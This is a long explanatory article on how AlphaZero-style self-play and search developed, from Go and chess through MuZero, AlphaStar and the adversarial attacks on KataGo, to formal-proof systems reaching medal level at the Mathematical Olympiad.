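AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some hand-built features. It was rated 1,119 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. Most of the improvement therefore came from better engineering. In separate tests, a newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more.

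Search mattered more than either change. It raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points. The network alone was slightly weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui.

Silver and colleagues compared self-play with imitation more directly by training a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. They suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a different strategy from humans.

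AlphaGo Zero's games give some support to this. Three hours into training, it went greedily for captures, much like a human beginner. It later rediscovered standard professional corner sequences, and eventually favoured variations that nobody had known. But it learned about "ladders", long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things people learn. Researchers later found that other superhuman Go programs had weaknesses a decent amateur would not have.

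### AlphaZero moved the method to chess

Go suits this type of neural network particularly well because the same rules apply everywhere on the board and every game ends in a win or a loss. In chess, by contrast, pawns only move forwards, a queen can cross the board in one move, and many games end in draws.

DeepMind made few changes to AlphaGo Zero to cope with this. AlphaGo Zero estimated the chance of winning, while AlphaZero predicts the expected result, counting a draw as 0. AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board, but AlphaZero doesn't, because a chess position can't be turned on its side. AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after that network had clearly beaten the old one in a test match, whereas AlphaZero updates a single network continuously.

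Silver and colleagues reported these results in a 2017 preprint. Elmo was a champion shogi program, and the Go opponent was the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
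| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. That speed required 5,000 TPUs to play the training games and another 64 to train the networks. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to play the same number of games.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. Its network takes much longer to evaluate a position, but the search spends far less time on bad moves. According to Silver and colleagues, a neural network may work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with alpha–beta search because any network sometimes gets a position badly wrong. Alpha–beta search looks for the best outcome that a player can force, so one overrated position can decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations, so individual errors tend to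 cancel out.

DeepMind used the same method for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights every time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero's general method remarkable but notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Was the Stockfish match fair?

The chess result quickly drew criticism. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published a comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who thought the match score meant little. DeepMind had given each program exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its ability to recognise critical moments and spend longer on them, which its programmers had put a lot of work into. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) carried the same criticism. Romstad also objected that Stockfish was a year old, had too little memory for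 storing positions, and was running far more parallel searches than anyone had properly tested. He expected many more draws under more normal conditions.

Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, complained that AlphaZero ran on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. That was true only of training. For the match, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish ran 64 parallel threads, more than any ordinary laptop could handle at the time. The hardware was hard to compare because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans", but found it exciting because chess now had two completely different kinds of superhuman player.

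Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind answered most of the complaints in a later paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero and Stockfish played a 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had when it won the computer championship in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It also won by a large margin against a newer version of Stockfish, and against one with a strong library of opening moves.

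AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that Stockfish came out ahead when AlphaZero had only a thirtieth of the time.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% of games in the first match to 84% in the second. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to 57%, which roughly halves its lead under the usual Elo formula, from about 100 Elo points to about 50. So the original match probably exaggerated the gap. DeepMind ran both matches itself, but AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in the second, so it is hard to argue that Stockfish was the better player.

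### What the method was given

DeepMind described AlphaZero as starting with no knowledge except the rules, which is nearly right. Nobody gave it piece values, opening theory or human games, but DeepMind's engineers did arrange the network to match the grid of the board and adjust the random noise to the number of legal moves in a typical position.

The rules are worth more than they sound, however, and board games come with other advantages that most tasks lack:

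- Exact rules: the program had a complete list of legal moves in every position. It never had to work out what its options were, as a manager or a doctor often does.
- A perfect simulator: the program could calculate exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves. Search depends on this, because looking ahead is of little use if the predicted consequences are wrong. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the consequences for itself.
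- Full information: both players could see the whole board. In poker or a business negotiation, the best move depends partly on things that the other side is hiding.
- A clear winner: every game ended with a result that a program could work out instantly. Even in Go this took some care. Human players usually stop once they agree who owns which territory, so DeepMind used a scoring rule for training that works on any final position. It also counted very long chess and shogi games as draws. Formal proof has a similarly clear verdict, which is why researchers could later apply the same idea to mathematics.
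- Unlimited free practice: losing a game cost nothing except computing time. AlphaZero's 44 million training games of chess took nine hours, or about 1,400 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many, and in most real work, such as surgery or running a company, each failed attempt would also do some damage.

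## How much of that skill survives outside the game?

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go in the sense that one training method produced a good player for each game, not that one trained player could handle all three. Each game had its own network. The chess network couldn't place a Go stone, because its outputs stand for chess moves.

The method's breadth was still new in 2017. Silver and colleagues point out that adapting earlier chess programs to any other problem took a lot of human effort. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program could be "general *and* strong". But AlphaZero's three games all have the advantages of board games, such as exact rules and full information, and later systems tested how many of these advantages the method needs.

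### Doing without some of the advantages of board games

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves in it, and recognise the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces all three uses with learned predictions. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers. A second part predicts how a move will change those numbers, and a third uses the numbers to predict good moves and the final result. The numbers don't have to describe a board, as long as the predictions are accurate.

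MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it at Go. It also set a record average score across 57 Atari video games. Search helped much less in the Atari games. Beyond about 100 simulations per move, more search brought no improvement, perhaps because MuZero's predictions were less accurate than in Go.

MuZero looked ahead without using the rules, but its training still used them to run the games and decide who had won. In the board games, it also received a list of legal moves for the current position. The common description of MuZero as learning without the rules is therefore only partly right. It also needed a great deal of practice. A version that DeepMind designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, more than five weeks of non-stop play.

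StarCraft II is harder in other ways. It is a war game in which both sides act at the same time, see only part of the map, and have about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar, described in Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, went back to learning from human games, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped. Imitating them put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked players before it had played any games against itself. In a simplified experiment, a version trained without human data had a lower rating than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A player that has learned to fight on the ground does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use them well.

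Plain self-play can also get stuck in a cycle, where strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DeepMind therefore trained a "league" of nearly 900 players, including "exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players, but even this one game took three main networks, one for each "race" a player can choose. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games.

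Hidden cards require a different kind of search. Someone who bets heavily only with good cards gives them away, so a poker program has to consider every hand that each player might hold. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) combined this kind of reasoning with self-play in one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a mostly invisible fugitive. The algorithm beat Slumbot, the best openly available program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, by an average of 0.7 chips per hand, with a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) of 100 chips. The extra generality made it weaker at games with full information, and it won two games out of 400 in one set of Go games against AlphaZero.

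AlphaTensor and AlphaDev applied the approach to problems that aren't games. The usual way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for shorter methods into a one-player game. It starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the table, and the player wins by reducing every entry to zero. Each move corresponds to one multiplication, so a shorter game gives a faster method, and reaching zero proves that the method is correct.

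AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Its single network trained on all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5, and what it learned on some sizes improved its results on others. The skill transferred, but only within one narrow family of problems.

AlphaDev plays a game in which it writes a very short computer program, one processor instruction per move. The reward depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18, and one for five numbers in 42 instead of 46. Engineers added these routines to a standard C++ library with several million users.

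In both cases, people did much of the work by choosing a problem, inventing the game and deciding how to score it. AlphaTensor also needed a new type of network and a large set of artificial practice problems with known answers.

| System | What it did without | What people still supplied | What it learned afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rules when looking ahead | Practice games, results and current legal moves | Each board or video game |
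| AlphaStar | Full information, turns and search during play | Human games, a simulator and a clear winner | Each of the three races |
| Student of Games | Full information | Exact rules and a clear winner | Each of the four games |
| AlphaTensor | An opponent | A game with an exact score | A family of matrix problems |
| AlphaDev | An opponent | A game with automatic tests | Short sorting programs |

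All of these systems relied on automatic scoring and practice that was easy to repeat. Their success is good evidence that the method works on many problems with these two features, but weak evidence about problems that lack them, such as running a hospital. A separate question is whether a trained player fully understands even its own game, and the best evidence on that comes from Go.

### How to beat KataGo

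*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. KataGo is free and was trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. The researchers froze a copy of it and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat that copy. The adversary's network started from random weights and played against increasingly strong versions of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than copy it. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack could query that network on any position but did not use its weights.

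The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn. The adversary secured one corner, scattered a few hopeless stones across KataGo's much larger territory, and passed. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed too. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, but the computer scoring rules counted them as alive, so KataGo lost. The trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Some Go players doubted that this was a "real" exploit because it depended on computer scoring, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023).

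Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which found a weakness unrelated to scoring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as almost impossible to capture. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

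More search made KataGo harder to beat, but did not save it:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 simulations. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096, and at 10 million it needs more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer.

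The adversary was not a good Go player. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a Go novice. *Human games*, a collection of the project's game records, includes two games that Wang won against it, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Pelrine was a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. He also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He beat that bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional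 would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Gleave and colleagues note that the best human players would struggle to win even 1%. Another team had separately attacked a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy used 800 simulations per move.

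### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained these rings, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended this defence and tested two more. Several of them had worked on the original attack. Against KataGo's own defence, they raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing the defence had taken. In February 2024, Wu added examples from their newer attacks to KataGo's training. Another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

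The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones in a position where it could normally take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the earlier adversaries, but the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. So the defence made attacks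 harder, particularly when KataGo searched deeply.

The third defence tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes each point on the board together with its neighbours. Wu suggested that such a network might judge a group's safety by a simple local rule, passing counts of nearby empty points from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, a count could travel all the way round and include the same points twice. A comment on *Go has been un-solved* estimates that a rule of this kind would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it.

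Replacing convolution with a different design did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and estimated that it reached the level of top human players. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, again using a ring. The original adversary, which had never played against the program, won 2.5%.

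This result rules out convolution as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. In self-play, the program's opponent is a copy with the same blind spot, so the copy rarely attacks a ring correctly and the program rarely loses by misjudging one. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown it directly. If it is right, training in a league like AlphaStar's, with separate players trained to look for weaknesses, might help.

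The approach in Student of Games is another candidate, because Schmid and colleagues proved that as computing power increases, its play approaches a strategy no opponent can exploit. But the proof assumes the network's estimates are reasonably accurate. Although KataGo's estimates are very accurate on average, they are badly wrong about rings, so it isn't clear that the guarantee would help in practice.

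### Do these failures matter?

KataGo's failures show that a program can play far better than any human on average without understanding everything that a decent amateur does. It is still superhuman against someone who plays normally. Many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them.

One reply is that humans have blind spots too. If someone could freeze a human champion, play a million games against them, and keep whatever worked, they would probably find a few reliable tricks. The comparison is also unfair to KataGo because a person who lost to the ring trick would be on guard in the next game, while the frozen copy of KataGo could not learn from its losses.

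Training the ring adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Later attackers don't need to repeat that training, so the weakness could matter in ordinary use even though it was hard to find. Pelrine learned the attack from game records, and other players have since used it against several more programs. Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations a program handles badly and doesn't require training an adversary.

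Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but they chose KataGo because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit. It was superhuman by a wide margin, and all its training games were against an opponent playing to win.

The failed defences are harder to explain away than the original attack. KataGo trained on many examples and learned to handle those particular rings, but it kept losing to slightly different ones. A novice who is shown the danger can learn to defend a ring, and changing its size or the stones inside it makes little difference to them.

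## How did formal-proof systems reach medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The systems that first reached medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in 2024, wrote their proofs in a formal language. Each step in such a proof is something like a move in a game, and a computer can check the finished proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go. This solves most of the problems that prevented DeepMind from simply running AlphaZero on olympiad problems, which have no board, no list of legal moves and no opponent.

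### The contest and its medals

Contestants sit two exams on consecutive days, with four and a half hours to solve three problems in each. Students from more than 100 countries sat them in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July 2026, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026). The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each problem is worth seven points, and markers give partial credit for incomplete solutions.

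The organisers set the medal cut-offs after marking, and the cut-offs vary with the difficulty of the papers. Roughly half of the contestants get a medal, and about a sixth of those medals are gold, so a medal reflects a contestant's rank that year. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that gold started at 29 points in 2024, when 58 of 609 contestants reached it. In 2025, gold required 35 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions.

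### How Lean checks a proof

The following lines of Lean state and prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

In words, the statement is that if a and b are even natural numbers, then a + b is even. The labels "ha" and "hb" refer to the assumptions that a is even and that b is even. The proof begins after the first "by".

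Each of the last three lines is a tactic, an instruction that changes what is left to prove. The first "obtain" uses the fact that a is even to get a number m with a = m + m. The second gets a number n from b in the same way. The last line gives m + n as half of a + b, and "omega", a built-in procedure for simple whole-number arithmetic, confirms this.

After every tactic, Lean lists the facts available and the goals that remain. Some tactics split one goal into several. Proof by induction, for example, usually leaves two, both of which must be proved. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Users can postpone a step by typing "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so a proof only counts if it contains no sorries. Most proofs use Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems already proved in Lean.

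None of this guards against proving the wrong theorem. If someone mistyped the claim above as "Even (a + a)", Lean would accept a proof that establishes nothing about a + b.

### AlphaGeometry: deduction plus a good guess

Google DeepMind tackled geometry separately, because Lean had little support for it. AlphaGeometry (2024) uses its own small language, in which "cong a b c d" means that AB and CD are equal in length. Its symbolic engine starts with the facts given in the problem and keeps applying a fixed list of geometric rules until it can deduce nothing new.

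A geometry proof often needs points that the problem doesn't give. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A textbook might mark the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The argument is easy to check, but someone has to think of D first, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

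AlphaGeometry gets these extra points, called auxiliary points, from a language model trained only on geometry. When the engine can't complete a proof, the model suggests a point, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram.

There were too few human-written problems to train the model, so the researchers generated their own. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A program draws a random diagram, and the engine deduces every fact it can from the diagram. For each fact, the program traces back which points and steps the proof needed. Any point that the proof needs but the problem doesn't mention becomes an example of a useful auxiliary point. The first AlphaGeometry trained on 100 million of these artificial problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 on about 300 million. Since none came from a contest,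 the model could not have memorised the test problems from this data.

AlphaGeometry 2 has a larger vocabulary than the original AlphaGeometry, which raised the share of olympiad geometry problems it can express from 66% to 88%. Its engine is also more than 300 times faster, cutting the average running time on a set of 25 hard problems from about 20 minutes to under four seconds. It runs several searches in parallel, and each can use facts proved by the others.

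Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2 on all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which they translated into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry solved 27 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with an average of 40.9 for human gold medallists. Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 failed to solve involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which it can't express.

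Much of the system's success came from trial and error rather than from geometric insight by the language model. The engine alone solved 16 of the 50 problems, and the full system solved another 26 using auxiliary points. When the model was limited to its most likely suggestion, with no search, the system solved two of those 26. With 32 varied suggestions, it solved nine.

Other researchers then found that simpler methods do nearly as well on an easier set of 30 problems, all of which the first AlphaGeometry can represent. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) revived a decades-old technique that turns a diagram into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) replaced the language model with HAGeo, a simple rule of thumb for choosing points, and also tried choosing them at random.

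| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| The same engine with Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Random auxiliary points | 25 |
| Average human gold medallist | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | 27 |
| HAGeo | 28 |
| TongGeometry | 30 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

Choosing points at random did as well as AlphaGeometry. A fast enough engine can try so many points that it hardly matters how well they are chosen, much as Deep Blue made up for crude judgement with speed. Learned judgement may still matter on the hardest problems. TongGeometry adds a second network that estimates how promising each partial solution is, and *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2024) credits this network for the solutions to the two most difficult problems in the set.

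### AlphaProof: AlphaZero with theorems

AlphaProof handles the olympiad's other subjects in Lean. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. The system combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero's training loop.

AlphaProof first needed problems to practise on, but people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate problems into Lean. It turned about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's (2025) press release on the paper. AlphaProof had to find the proofs of these statements itself.

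Many of the translations were wrong, but the errors did limited damage because a mistranslated problem is often still a definite mathematical statement, which AlphaProof can practise proving or disproving. *DeepMind's latest* quotes Thomas Hubert, who helped to lead the project, as saying that there are "many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations".

AlphaProof searches possible proofs of a statement much as AlphaZero searches possible games. Each position is an unfinished Lean proof, and each move is a tactic that the network generates.

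A tactic that splits a goal into parts succeeds only if every part does. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on an explanation by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, the search therefore scores such a tactic by its hardest part. For example, a proof by induction with one hopeless half is hopeless even if the other half is trivial.

The network then learns from the search, as in AlphaZero's loop, and becomes more likely to suggest tactics that led to a proof Lean accepted. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

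AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. For each problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and learned from the successes until it could solve the original. If a problem was about all whole numbers, for instance, a variation might cover only even ones. Soon after the announcement, Rute (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*, suspected that this training contributed greatly to the system's success. Many earlier provers sampled one proof after another without learning from previous attempts.

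AlphaZero did nothing comparable, since its network stayed the same during a match. There are other differences too:

| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A pre-trained language model |
| Position | The board | An unfinished Lean proof |
| Possible moves | A short, complete list | Any text that Lean accepts as a tactic |
| Opponent | A copy of itself | None |
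| Practice material | Games it plays against itself | Translated problems and variations on them |
| Possible results | Win, draw or loss | Proof, disproof or neither |

The lack of an opponent causes the most trouble. A program that plays against itself always faces someone of exactly its own strength, so the practice gets harder as the program improves. Theorems don't get harder as a prover improves. It learns nothing from easy ones, and it never finds a proof to learn from when they are far too hard. Later developers have had to control the difficulty themselves. The Chinese technology company ByteDance explains in *Seed-Prover* (2025) that it dropped any problem its prover could already solve more than a quarter of the time, and generated easier versions of those that were too hard.

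A failed search for a proof is also less informative than a lost game, because it doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. Trying to disprove each statement as well as prove it settles only some of these cases.

### Four problems out of six

In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. They got full marks on four problems and nothing on the other two.

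| Problem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof |

Only five of the 609 human contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest in the contest. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist who helped mark the solutions, called it "very impressive" that the program could find such a non-obvious construction.

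AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds. It added a point E that makes a right angle with A and B, which creates the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needs.

The combinatorics problems went much worse. In Problem 5, contestants have to find how many attempts a snail called Turbo needs to be sure of crossing a grid of 2,024 rows with hidden monsters in it. The answer is three, and a person can explain the strategy with a sketch. In Lean, someone first has to define the grid, the monsters, what the snail remembers and what counts as a strategy. Much of what is obvious in the sketch then needs its own proof.

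The score was equivalent to a silver medal, but the conditions differed from those students face. AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while students have nine hours for all six. People also translated the problems by hand into Lean and AlphaGeometry's language.

It is debatable how much the translation helped. It revealed no part of a proof, but understanding a problem correctly is part of solving it, and computers could not yet do this reliably. When Chervonyi and colleagues asked Gemini to translate 44 past geometry problems, it got 33 right. Even the English wording can be uncertain. *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, reports that the online copies it used frequently contradict one another.

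Some readers had a more serious worry, that people had solved part of Problem 6 for the system. The problem asks for the smallest value that a certain quantity can take, and the Lean statement that Google DeepMind published already contains the answer, 2. DeepMind says that the system generated candidate answers and then tried to prove or disprove them, and its acknowledgements credit a team that built separate "informal systems" for finding final answers. So the Lean prover had help finding the number, but from other systems rather than from people.

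### Aristotle and Seed-Prover

A year later, systems from two more companies solved five of the six problems with computer-checked proofs. Both missed Problem 6, as did the general language models that won gold that year.

Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic, begins with a proof in ordinary language and breaks it into lemmas, which are small intermediate results. It translates the lemmas into Lean and tries to prove each one with a tree search similar to AlphaProof's. If the main theorem still isn't proved, Aristotle marks which lemmas it proved, revises the list and starts again. Like AlphaProof, it also retrains on its own attempts while working on a problem. People still translated the six problems into Lean by hand, but Aristotle translated all its own lemmas.

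The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) gives an example of how formal checking catches errors. While working on Problem 4, Aristotle wrote an informal argument that confused two meanings of "decreasing", going down at one step and going down at every step. A tired marker might have missed the error, but Lean rejected the argument, and Aristotle fixed it while keeping the main idea.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, checks it in Lean and uses the error messages to rewrite it, instead of running a tree search over individual tactics. This is far more efficient than starting afresh each time. One problem from the 2022 olympiad took up to 8,192 independent attempts, but ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover could solve it with the equivalent of 64 to 256 attempts when it could make corrections.

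For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover generates about 5,000 conjectures about the objects in the question. For a problem about an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover then spends days trying to prove or disprove them all. This produces several thousand proved facts, and it selects a few hundred to use in the main proof. Problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 olympiad needed this method. A separate engine solved Problem 2, the geometry question, in two seconds.

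Aristotle searches step by step and Seed-Prover doesn't, so AlphaZero's kind of search can't be essential for reaching this level. The Harmonic team notes that the lead on other theorem-proving tests had also alternated between the two designs. Both systems use a large language model that plans in ordinary language, split problems into lemmas, and were trained using Lean to check whether a proof had succeeded.

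These provers are less specialised than AlphaZero, which started with no prior training. Aristotle and Seed-Prover both began as language models trained on large amounts of text, and Aristotle's model has more than 200 billion weights. Their specialisation came from later training on mathematics and from the software built around them. By 2026, developers were getting comparable results by connecting general language models to Lean, with no special training in formal proof.

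### AxiomProver and the perfect score

AxiomProver, built by the start-up Axiom Math, is a team of AI agents that work together on a Lean proof. It first attracted attention at the Putnam, a very hard contest for North American university students. It had solved eight of the twelve problems when the December 2025 exam ended and solved the other four over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. The first problem took 110 minutes and 652 lines of Lean.

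The proofs are long because Lean requires every detail. Axiom Math (2026) describes one argument that people find obvious but that took AxiomProver 518 minutes and 2,054 lines. The company was more surprised by its success in combinatorics, which many teams had mostly given up on, and by not needing a separate geometry engine.

AxiomProver then solved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad in Lean, scoring 42 out of 42, and Axiom Math published the proofs. The language model from Xiaohongshu (RedNote) got the same score, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

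In two years, formal provers went from solving four problems to solving six, and they came to need less help. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language and it writes the Lean statement itself. A person still has to check the translation.

### From contests to research

Contest problems have short solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. Research problems are harder, and the provers' record on them is mixed.

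Aristotle has done useful work on easier problems. During its training it proved several well-known theorems that were missing from Mathlib. It also worked through some chapters of a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, found four exercises that were false as written, and gave a counterexample for each.

Aristotle could not fully translate the existing proofs in two recent research papers into Lean. On one, it ran for 40 hours and left two gaps, which were the deepest parts of the argument. On the other, it ran for 24 hours and produced 24 lines, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports these results and presents a rival system that completed both, so the test may not have been the most favourable to Aristotle. But an earlier version of LeanMarathon had also stalled, with 26 gaps.

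Formal-proof systems can solve some open problems, though their success rate is low. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a trial on 353 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best system solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler system, in which a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

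According to Axios, five journals had accepted papers based on AxiomProver's proofs by May 2026, and people wrote those papers. Some of the system's later results relied on people for more than writing. Axiom Math describes the proof of one conjecture about polynomials as the product of weeks of collaboration between mathematicians and AI.

### What the provers can do outside mathematics

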